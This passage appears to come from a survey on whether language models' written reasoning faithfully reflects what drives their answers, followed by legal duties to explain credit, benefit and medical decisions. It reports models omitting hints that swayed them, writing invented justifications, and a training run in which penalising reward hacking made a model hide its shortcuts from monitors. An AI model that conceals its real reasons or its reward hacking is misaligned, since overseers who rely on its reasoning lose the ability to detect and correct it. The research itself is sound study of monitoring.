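A model that can answer a question immediately has little need for written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues saw this with addition problems, where models relied more on their reasoning when the sums were harder, and larger models relied on it less. On seven of their eight ordinary tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model.

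The most extreme cases are problems that no model of a given design can solve without writing out intermediate results. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that on "maximally serial" tasks of this kind, a model's accuracy depends entirely on the content of its reasoning. If a tester replaces the reasoning with text that doesn't draw on it, accuracy falls to what the model could achieve without reasoning, regardless of its training. The theorem applies to the reasoning as a whole, so individual steps may still be redundant.

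Jia and Mu tested the range in between with a version of error insertion in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). They took correct solutions with at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often three models ended with a wrong answer, with their accuracy on the original questions in brackets.

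| Model | School maths | Exam questions in many subjects | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Jia and Mu changed numbers or operations in the maths problems but inserted false statements in the other tasks, so they tested both kinds of error on easy and hard arithmetic with Gemma. Both led to more wrong answers on the hard problems. Changed numbers led to wrong answers 3.9% of the time on the easy problems and 64.5% on the hard ones, while false statements did so 6.5% of the time on the easy problems and 18.6% on the hard ones.

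Part of the trend comes from scoring mistakes. Two human annotators checked a random sample and found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They found 15% for the exam questions and none for school maths, so the tasks stayed in the same order but the differences were smaller. All three models are small, and difficulty is not the only factor, since DeepSeek rarely followed errors even on tasks it often failed.

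A right answer after an altered step is also ambiguous. The question was still in the input, so the model could have ignored the altered step and solved the problem again from the question. But a model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has clearly read the altered step, even though its answer didn't change.

Zhai and colleagues found the same effect of difficulty when they truncated the model's reasoning. From the easiest to the hardest level of competition maths, the share of steps that DeepSeek-R1 could do without fell from 71.5% to 58.9%, and the average number of steps it needed rose from 1.6 to 19. Yet when they removed one step at a time, the share of steps that mattered was lower on competition problems than on school maths for three of the four models. Solutions to hard problems are longer, so each step is a smaller part of the whole. A tester who relied on single-step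 removal could wrongly conclude that reasoning matters less on hard problems.

### Dependence between steps

Since early steps can influence the answer through later ones, it also helps to know how the steps depend on one another. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) use a language model to identify which earlier steps each step logically needs. They then measure how much the probabilities of each step depend on those earlier steps and how much on the rest of the preceding text. Their unfaithfulness score is the share of this dependence that comes from the rest of the text.

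In the hospital case, step 4 logically needs the guideline and one of the lab reports. If the assistant had also mentioned the parking letter, and mentioning it made step 4 more likely, the extra dependence would raise the score.

The score responded to deliberately hidden influences. The researchers gave Qwen3-30B the answer it had already reached, said an expert agreed with that answer, and told the model not to mention this. The share of unexplained dependence in the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of maths problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set.

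Models tended to be less certain of answers with higher scores, with a rank correlation between score and uncertainty of 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. The score had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was correct, so a tester could not use it to find wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues also removed every step that did not lead logically to the answer and had the models answer again. In eight of ten combinations of model and dataset, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point. Removing the steps together gives better evidence that they are dispensable than removing them one at a time, because one removed step can't make up for the loss of another. But it shows only that the models didn't need those steps once the rest of the reasoning was written. The removed steps may have helped the models write the rest.

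### Findings that hold across methods

The best-supported of these findings is that answers depend more on written reasoning when the problem is too hard for the model to answer easily without it. Tests that truncate the reasoning, tests that insert errors into it, and a mathematical proof all support this. The main exceptions, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, suggest that training also matters.

It is much less clear which training makes individual steps necessary. Basu and Chakraborty credit reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, citing o4-mini and two DeepSeek-R1 models. But the two DeepSeek models are smaller ones trained on the full R1's written solutions, and related models gave very different results on the same set of school maths problems.

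| Study | Model | Change to the reasoning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and Chakraborty | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | Remove one sentence | 91.3% of sentences necessary |
| Zhai and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Remove one step | 0% of steps necessary |
| Zhai and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Remove one step | At most 8.9% of steps necessary |
| Jia and Mu | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Alter one step and continue | 5.1% wrong answers |

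The models differ in size, and the researchers divided up the reasoning differently, but neither difference obviously explains a gap this large. Finding the cause would require running the procedures on the same model and text. Basu and Chakraborty's counterexample, Grok-4, is also weak. Its developer had not disclosed how it trained the model, and Basu and Chakraborty inferred from the model's behaviour in their tests that the developer had not used this kind of reinforcement learning.

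For the hospital's assistant, the tester should therefore change more than one step at a time. She could change "poor" to "normal" in both steps about the lab reports, delete everything after them and let the assistant continue. She should also have it continue from the unaltered steps, to see whether its answer varies even without the change. If only the altered version leads to the usual dose, the recommendation depends on what the reasoning says about the kidneys. If both lead to the lower dose, the assistant may have reread the lab reports in the record, and she would need to repeat the test with those reports altered too.

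## Does reasoning that the model needs mention everything that influenced the answer?

Suppose the tester finds that the assistant's four written steps are both necessary for its recommendation and sufficient to lead a reader to the lower dose. The steps can still omit something that influenced the answer. For example, the kidney results in both lab reports might be borderline, and the heading "Renal Clinic" on the parking letter might sway the assistant towards calling them "poor" without the steps ever mentioning the letter.

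An explanation is *complete* if it mentions every important influence on the answer. Necessity and sufficiency do not guarantee completeness, because neither depends on why the model wrote its reasoning.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers usually test whether an explanation is complete by adding a factor themselves, so that they know what it should mention. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations supported the chosen answer and never mentioned the order.

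Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a similar experiment with two reasoning models. The researchers added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

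Anthropic pointed out that these questions were too easy to require written reasoning. A model that can take the answer straight from a hint doesn't need to write about the hint, so omissions might become rare once a model has to write out its reasoning to reach the answer.

Two of Anthropic's findings suggest that hard questions are not enough to make models mention everything that influenced their answers. The models tended to mention hints less often on harder questions. Training Claude to make more use of its reasoning on difficult maths and coding problems raised the rate at which it mentioned hints, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The hint is just as easy to use on a harder question, even though reasoning is more useful there.

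### Clues that take work to understand

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints themselves harder. It used maths problems that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts, so a right answer almost certainly came from the hint. Some of the 131 hints stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. METR also measured how likely each model was to work out a hint without writing any reasoning, and counted the hint as needing reasoning if that probability was 1% or less. By this measure, none of the three Anthropic hints that METR reused needed reasoning.

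METR examined 21,272 runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 or Qwen3-235B used a clue that needed reasoning. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed how it worked out the clue nor mentioned using one.

This standard was lenient. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then later adds 7. It passes because the calculation is visible, even though the dream is made up. The models were not reliably faithful, even when the clue was complex, under the stricter standard that they acknowledge the clue. METR also had to use an unusual prompt because the models otherwise ignored most clues. It acknowledges that this prompt may have made them mention clues more often than they normally would.

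METR then gave another model, o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. The second model correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of the runs without one. Even when the clue was trivial, it identified 99% of the runs that had one. A model that cannot solve a maths problem will usually lack a valid derivation of the right answer, which reveals that it used a clue. Detection may be harder in a hospital, where an assistant influenced by the parking letter could still write a sound argument from the lab reports and the guideline.

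### Levels of necessity

In METR's hard cases, the model needed its reasoning to use the clue. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, point out that a model may need reasoning to reach an answer but not to take a particular factor into account. They distinguish four levels, each stricter than the last. The examples concern how a patient's age influences a diagnosis.

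| Level | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model may not need its reasoning at all. | The diagnosis is easy enough to give immediately. |
| 1 | The model needs its reasoning to reach the answer. | It has to convert the lab values to other units first, but can then allow for age in a single step. |
| 2 | The model needs its reasoning to process the factor. | Age subtly biases the reasoning throughout, and the model cannot apply it separately. |
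| 3.m | The model needs at least *m* consecutive computation steps devoted mainly to the factor. | It has to work out at length what the patient's age implies. |

(A computation step here is one forward pass, the processing that produces a single token.)

Bürger and colleagues count a case as Level 1 if the model gives the answer less than 1% of the time when they make it skip its reasoning. They read this probability from the model's output. At Level 1, the reasoning therefore cannot be a justification for an answer that the model already had before it started writing. This test is stronger than removing single steps, which can make useful reasoning look unnecessary when the steps overlap.

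### Estimating how often a factor goes unmentioned

To find out whether an attribute such as age influenced the answer, Bürger and colleagues remove the sentence that contains it from the prompt and compare three probabilities of the same target answer:

- p11, with the attribute and with reasoning;
- p01, without the attribute but with reasoning;
- p10, with the attribute but without reasoning, which has to be below 0.01 for Level 1.

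If the attribute makes the answer more likely, the smallest share of target answers that it must have influenced is:

R = (p11 − p01) / p11

R has the same formula as the lower limit on the probability of necessity. The score is the share of target answers whose reasoning mentions the attribute's influence, divided by R and capped at 1. A score below 1 means that the reasoning mentions the influence less often than the influence must have occurred.

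Suppose the hospital's assistant chooses among ten doses and almost never picks 20 mg when it answers without reasoning. With the parking letter in the record, it picks 20 mg in 500 of 1,000 runs, so p11 is 0.5. Without the letter, it picks 20 mg in 300 of 1,000 runs, so p01 is 0.3. R is then (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.4, so the letter influenced at least 200 of the 500 recommendations. If the reasoning mentions the letter's influence in 5% of the 500, or 25 recommendations, the score is 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125. The reasoning therefore fails to mention the letter's influence in at least 175 of the recommendations it affected.

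The comparison cannot identify those 175 because the assistant's answer varies from run to run anyway. Bürger and colleagues therefore judge a model's reasoning over many runs and make no claim about any single run.

R can also be much too low. In one of their examples, a model relies on a lab value every time and always gives the right diagnosis, but without that value it would still be right half the time from other evidence. R is therefore 0.5, although the true share of cases in which the model relies on the value is 1. Because of this redundancy, the reasoning only has to mention the lab value half the time to get the highest score.

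### What the reasoning left out

Bürger and colleagues chose tasks with many possible answers, so that a model would rarely be right by luck. Two were medical tasks, one with 10 thyroid conditions and the other with 48 diseases. In the third, the model had to name an athlete's sport from 14 options. The target was always the correct answer.

A second model labelled each attribute as absent from the reasoning, merely mentioned, or actively used. Only active use counted, because models often restate all the patient's details at the start and then ignore some of them. The labels matched human labels 93–95% of the time. The researchers also read ten examples of each apparent omission and agreed with the labels every time.

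They included a patient case only if the attribute raised the probability of the correct answer by more than eight percentage points. They used separate runs to select the cases and to score them. Otherwise, cases that passed the cutoff by luck would have made R look too high and the score too low.

On the thyroid task, two attributes of the patient influenced Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses but almost never appeared as reasons. On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field called "query on thyroxine", which refers to a thyroid hormone that doctors also prescribe, influenced at least 24%. These percentages apply only to the cases that passed the cutoff, so they do not show how often the two attributes influenced the model's diagnoses in general. The scores for both attributes were close to zero even where the model needed its reasoning. On the task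 with 48 diseases, the scores for sex and age were also well below 1.

The influence of sex may have been legitimate. It made the correct diagnosis more likely, and Bürger and colleagues suggest that the model may have applied different reference ranges to men and women without saying so. Sex may instead have slightly biased many steps of the reasoning, or the model may have considered it without writing about it. A doctor might approve of using different reference ranges and object to the slight biases, but she could not tell from the written reasoning which had happened.

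### Whether the influence passed through the reasoning

These results establish Level 1. To test for Level 2, Bürger and colleagues checked whether the model could have added the two attributes at the end, after finishing the rest of its reasoning:

1. They took reasoning that the model had written without the attribute in its prompt.
2. They made the model answer at 20 points along the way and found the earliest point after which its preferred answer stayed the same.
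3. At that point they added the attribute to the prompt, but kept the reasoning and the model's internal record of it unchanged. They then measured how far the probability of the correct answer moved.

If the model could apply the attribute separately, the probability should have moved by about as much as in the original comparison. It moved only about 7% as much for sex and 14% as much for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence seems to have passed through reasoning that did not mention the attribute, much like the parking letter's effect on the word "poor". The test covered one of the ten thyroid conditions. The model's probabilities may also be harder to change just after it has settled on an answer, which would make the late effect look smaller.

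### Assumptions and the next level

The method assumes that the model reaches the target answer independently of the attribute no more often when the attribute is present than when it is absent. It also assumes that an attribute with a clear effect on the answer is a key factor that the reasoning should mention. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that an attribute could have such an effect just by changing the answer in many close cases, and some readers might not expect an explanation to include that. The eight-point cutoff makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

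The score also doesn't penalise a model for naming too many attributes. A model that called every attribute influential would get a perfect score, because the method can show that an attribute mattered but not that it didn't. The experiments took about 5,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, which is partly why they covered only four models, with at most 31 billion parameters each. Larger models may behave differently.

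Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become a reliable guide at Level 3.m, once *m* is large enough. They note that an earlier study by Emmons and colleagues, which very likely reached that level, found perfect or nearly perfect results. METR's hard clues seem to belong there too, since the models had to work through the clue. That would explain why METR found only three possible failures in 21,272 runs, while the thyroid task produced omissions. Different standards are a less likely explanation, because both studies gave credit for visibly using a factor, even if the model didn't say that the factor had influenced its answer.

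In the hospital example, if the assistant can't do a long dose calculation without writing it out, the doctor can expect to see the calculation in its reasoning. She has less reason to expect the reasoning to mention a patient's sex, a heading or anything else that the assistant can take into account without writing it down.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues list four requirements for a faithful explanation: each step matters to the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning, the reasoning is sound, and the explanation is complete. A complete explanation discloses all the critical causes of the answer, but it doesn't have to record every internal computation. By their definition, an explanation that omits an influential hint is unfaithful.

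*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that calling a chain of thought unfaithful because it omits a hint confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A language model does many things in parallel, and a short text can describe only some of them, so the omission may be ordinary summarizing. The paper offers three kinds of evidence from small Llama and Gemma models.

First, other tests often disagreed with the hint test. One trains a model to unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. Among the Llama-3.2-3B explanations that had failed the hint test and were suitable for unlearning, at least half contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. But this shows only that the model used something it wrote, and a model can do that while still leaving out the hint.

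Second, the models sometimes mentioned a hint when given more attempts. With the hint about the Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma but below 50% for the two Llama models. The paper argues that this rate would stay flat if the explanations were truly unfaithful, so it takes a rising rate as a sign of incompleteness. However, the rate rises whenever a model mentions the hint even occasionally. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning it, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of 16 would, but a doctor normally reads only one. For two other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference, and the paper accepts that summarizing does not explain those omissions.

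Third, a hint affected the answer partly through reasoning that never mentioned the hint. This counts against the view that such reasoning is only a justification added afterwards, and it agrees with what Bürger and colleagues found for sex and thyroxine. A reader can therefore follow the reasoning that produced an answer and still miss something that influenced it.

Neither side expects an explanation to include everything, so they are closer than their titles suggest. They differ mainly over whether a factor that changes the answer is important enough that the explanation must mention it. A hint that reverses the answer seems important by any ordinary standard. A summary can omit a cause, but it should not replace it with an invented one, as some explanations do. Anthropic describes a model that sees a hint pointing to the wrong answer on a medical question ("fish" as a cause of cancer)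 and then writes a long argument for why fish is correct.

Barez and colleagues respond that even if hint tests overstate the problem, any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous where people rely on the reasoning. They classified 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 14 of the 35 medical papers had methods or safety claims that depended on treating the chain of thought as an account of the model's actual computation.

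### A training penalty that changed what the model mentioned

How often a model mentions an influence also depends on its training. Bürger and colleagues expect reliable reasoning at Level 3.m only if training has not put direct pressure on what the model writes there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run where Google observed the effect of such pressure because it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

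The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

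If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

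## What do rules on credit, medical and public decisions require of stated reasons?

Legal rules on explaining decisions rarely use "sufficient" and "necessary" as researchers do. They require "principal reasons", "main elements" or "meaningful information", or a basis that a professional can review. Whether such a phrase calls for sufficient or necessary evidence depends on the rest of the rule and on what the recipient is supposed to do with the explanation.

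### Principal reasons for refusing credit

The most detailed of these rules covers credit in the United States. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a loan, closes an account or worsens its terms generally has to give the customer specific reasons. The details are in Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Its *§ 1002.9 Notifications* normally gives the lender 30 days to notify the applicant and requires it either to state the reasons or to tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be "specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", so the lender can't just write that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

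The bureau's official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several conditions:

- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- It has to name a factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she cannot see what that has to do with repaying a loan.
- It need not explain how or why the factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough.
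- It may give any number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help her.

The accuracy requirement means that a stated reason must be one actually used in the decision, not just one that could support it. The CFPB (2024) gave an example in a since-withdrawn circular on its sample forms. If an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession, a notice that gives "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rule. Low expected income could justify a refusal, and the lender may even treat her profession as a sign of it, but the algorithm scored her profession.

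The ban on leaving out a principal reason requires a limited form of completeness. A lender can omit minor factors, but it must state every principal reason, even one that the form has no box for. If five factors were all principal reasons, the lender would have to name all five, despite the advice against listing more than four.

The reasons must also come from the stage that led to the refusal. If an applicant passes the credit scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the notice has to give the factors that the officer reviewed. A separate law requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered it, but this list explains one input to the decision and does not replace the reasons for the refusal.

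### Necessary, sufficient or just large?

Regulation B comes closest to requiring a sufficient reason when lenders refuse applicants automatically. Lenders that turn down everyone who has declared bankruptcy, for example, must disclose that factor. The bankruptcy is sufficient for the refusal because nothing else in the application could change the result. It may not be necessary, since the applicant might have failed on other grounds too.

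For ordinary credit scores, the interpretation gives two acceptable methods of choosing reasons and allows others that produce substantially similar results. In both methods, the creditor picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

Suppose a lender adds up points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 200. An applicant has 160.

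| Factor | Her points | Average near the passing score | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 65 | 25 | 70 | 30 |
| Card balances | 30 | 50 | 20 | 45 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 40 | 5 | 60 | 25 |
| Income | 55 | 45 | −10 | 50 | −5 |
| Total | 160 | 200 | 40 | 225 | 65 |

If the notice gives two reasons, the first method yields payment history and card balances, while the second yields payment history and length of credit history. Both notices are accurate about what the lender scored, and both methods are acceptable under the interpretation.

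Both methods measure how much each factor contributed to the applicant's shortfall, and the size of that shortfall depends on whom the lender compares her with. Neither method tests whether a factor was necessary. Raising her payment history score to the near-passing average would give her 185 points, which is still a refusal. Raising her card balances score to the near-passing average as well would give her 205 and a loan. If she raised her length of credit history score to that average instead of her card balances score, she would have only 190.

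### Factors that work together

Each factor in this scorecard has its own points, but in a machine-learning model the effect of one factor can depend on another, so a factor may have no separate score to compare with an average. Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for such models, which the bank later applied to patent. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the lender first groups related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand. It then compares the applicant with a reference profile that it would approve, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two risk scores among the factors. Finally, it names the factors with the largest shares.

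The lender must choose the reference profile. Nair and colleagues illustrated their procedure with a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure, but the procedure also works with other profiles. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law favours a profile close to the approval line. The notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and one of the official methods uses applicants near the passing score. This comparison also shows her where she fell short of approval, which is more useful than learning where she fell short of an excellent applicant.

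They found no such clear answer on how to treat factors that act jointly. In their example, four factors raise an applicant's risk score, measured as the log-odds that she will default. A short credit history and high utilization (using much of her available credit) together add 4, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whether or not the other factors are present. The total is 9.5. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose total is above 6.

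| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the score if she corrects only this | New total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | approved |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | approved |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 6.5 | refused |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7 | refused |

The Shapley values split the joint 4 points equally between her short credit history and her high utilization, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and credit inquiries instead. Yet correcting either her history or her utilization would help her more than correcting either factor in the notice. With this cutoff, her short history and high utilization are each necessary for the refusal, but the notice omits both. Late payments and inquiries together are not sufficient for the refusal, since they add only 5.5 points. She could also get the loan by correcting both of them, but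 that would be harder.

The omission matters most if the data are wrong. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if someone had misreported her utilization, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fail lenders in the reverse case, where the factors are redundant, like the hospital's two lab reports. Suppose that *either* a short history or high utilization is enough to trigger the 4-point penalty, and the applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor scores zero, although the penalty is the largest part of her total.

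Her total is still 9.5, and the Shapley shares are still 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, but no single correction now brings the total down to 6. She has to correct both her history and her utilization, or both her late payments and her inquiries. Correcting one from each pair is not enough. Two applicants can therefore have the same Shapley shares even though lowering utilization alone is enough for only one of them.

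Regulation B requires a notice to give the actual principal reasons, but it doesn't settle which ranking to use. It has no rule for dividing a joint effect and doesn't require the notice to explain how factors combine. Shanklin and colleagues see a case for Shapley shares, which avoid counting a joint effect in full for several factors. They also see a case against them, because notices are supposed to help applicants find errors and improve their applications. They conclude that a lender using the shares has to justify that choice, and they don't offer a replacement.

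A lender could at least detect both cases by testing pairs of factors as well as single ones. "Your credit history and utilization together" would be a more useful reason than either factor alone, and the interpretation does not prohibit it.

### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

The CFPB once told lenders, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), that they could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Failing to understand their own model was no defence. The circular also warned that explanation methods applied after a decision only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations. That requirement would make the reliability of the tests a legal concern as well as a scientific one.

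In its later circular, the CFPB explained that a lender cannot just tick the closest item on the bureau's sample form if that item is inaccurate or too vague. For example, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of the kinds of shops she uses would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other documents. It explained in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that it wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on firms, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It also argued that nobody could have relied heavily on non-binding guidance. It did not identify a legal error in either circular.

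The bureau withdrew its explanation of how the duty applies to AI, but the duty remains. It kept the official interpretation, which requires a description of the factors actually scored. Other agencies and state authorities also enforce credit law.

Shanklin and colleagues note that the 2026 changes to Regulation B left in place the notice duty and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule of 22 April removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, according to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

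Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts development association filed the more recent one on 29 October (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). They want the court to overturn three changes, none of which concerns the notices (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

Accurate reasons may matter more now that the effects test is gone. One purpose of the notices is to discourage discrimination, since lenders who must explain their decisions are less able to act on a forbidden reason. The notices can do this only if lenders have to give the reasons they used. If any reason that supported the refusal were acceptable, a lender that had refused someone because of her race could cite her short credit history.

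### Meaningful information under European data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. The EU's Court of Justice explained this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too poor.

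The Court held that she had a right to learn the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her personal data to reach this result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. As in Regulation B, an explanation that merely supports the result would fail, because the explanation has to describe what the company did with her data.

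The Court also suggested that a national court could accept information about how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. This resembles a test of necessity and is close to a contrastive explanation, but the Court did not require it in every case.

The suggestion also does not specify whether to change one item at a time or several. In the credit example where either of two factors triggers the penalty, a company could truthfully report that no single change would have altered the decision. The applicant would not learn that correcting both factors would have got her the loan.

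The explanation is supposed to help the person affected by the decision use her other rights under the GDPR, which include giving her own view, contesting the decision and having a person review it. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much she may see. The authority or court can therefore compare the explanation with the underlying information.

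These rights apply only if the decision is automated. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. The rule would probably not cover a decision by a doctor who reviews the hospital assistant's advice and makes up her own mind.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which people take part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right exists only where other EU law does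 not already provide it.

Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for assessing people's credit, deciding on public benefits, and selecting job applicants. Most medical AI counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a patient normally could not use Article 86 to ask about the hospital assistant's recommendation.

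Suppose an official refuses someone a benefit after a system rates her claim as suspicious. The official could explain that the rating prompted a closer check and that the claim was refused because of undeclared income. This explanation covers the system's role and the main element of the decision, but not why the system flagged her claim. Article 86 does not clearly require the official to explain the flag. If the official had simply adopted the rating, the main elements would arguably have to include whatever produced it, since the decision would have no other grounds.

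Article 86 therefore calls for an accurate account of how the decision was made, and for that account to cover all the "main" elements. It does not define "main" or require the account to show whether an element was necessary or sufficient for the result.

Its date of application is also not entirely clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems in Annex III. The postponement affects credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

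But the postponed rules are in Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* applies the Act from 2 August 2026, with exceptions that do not include Article 86. On a plain reading, the right in Article 86 has applied since that date.

An organisation could still argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027, because the postponed chapter contains Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. The postponement also covers developers' duty to give customers the information they need to interpret a system's output, so even if the right to an explanation already applies, a public body may have to explain a decision before its supplier has to help.

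### A basis that clinicians can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approaches explanations differently, because its rule determines whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software for health professionals that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
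- It supports professionals or gives them recommendations.
- It lets them independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA can regulate software that fails one of these conditions as a device, but failing does not make the software unlawful. The agency explains the conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation usually lost the exemption. The FDA now does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could help the developer of the hospital's assistant, which recommends one dose.

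The pharmacist's check of whether the basis supports the recommendation is the kind of review the law refers to, so the basis must at least justify the recommendation.

It is less clear whether the "basis" must also be what the software used. Suppose the assistant took the dose from memory and then attached the guideline. The pharmacist could still review a sound argument and reach her own conclusion, which is the purpose of the condition. But she would not have seen the basis of the recommendation in the ordinary sense.

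The guidance partly addresses use. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they developed it with and how well it performed in validation. It also recommends showing the relevant information about the patient, including missing or unexpected values. The pharmacist might then notice that the assistant had no recent lab report. But a general description of a language model would not reveal whether this recommendation depended on the guideline or on the heading of a parking letter. The guidance does not call for a test of necessity or sufficiency that could reveal this.

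The condition also depends on the professional having time to read the explanation. The FDA does not consider independent review realistic when a professional has to act urgently, so software for urgent decisions can count as a device however good its explanations are. Experiments are needed to measure how well professionals catch errors when they do have time.

### What the reader can do with the reasons

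| Rule | Who receives the explanation, and what they can do | What the rule calls for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
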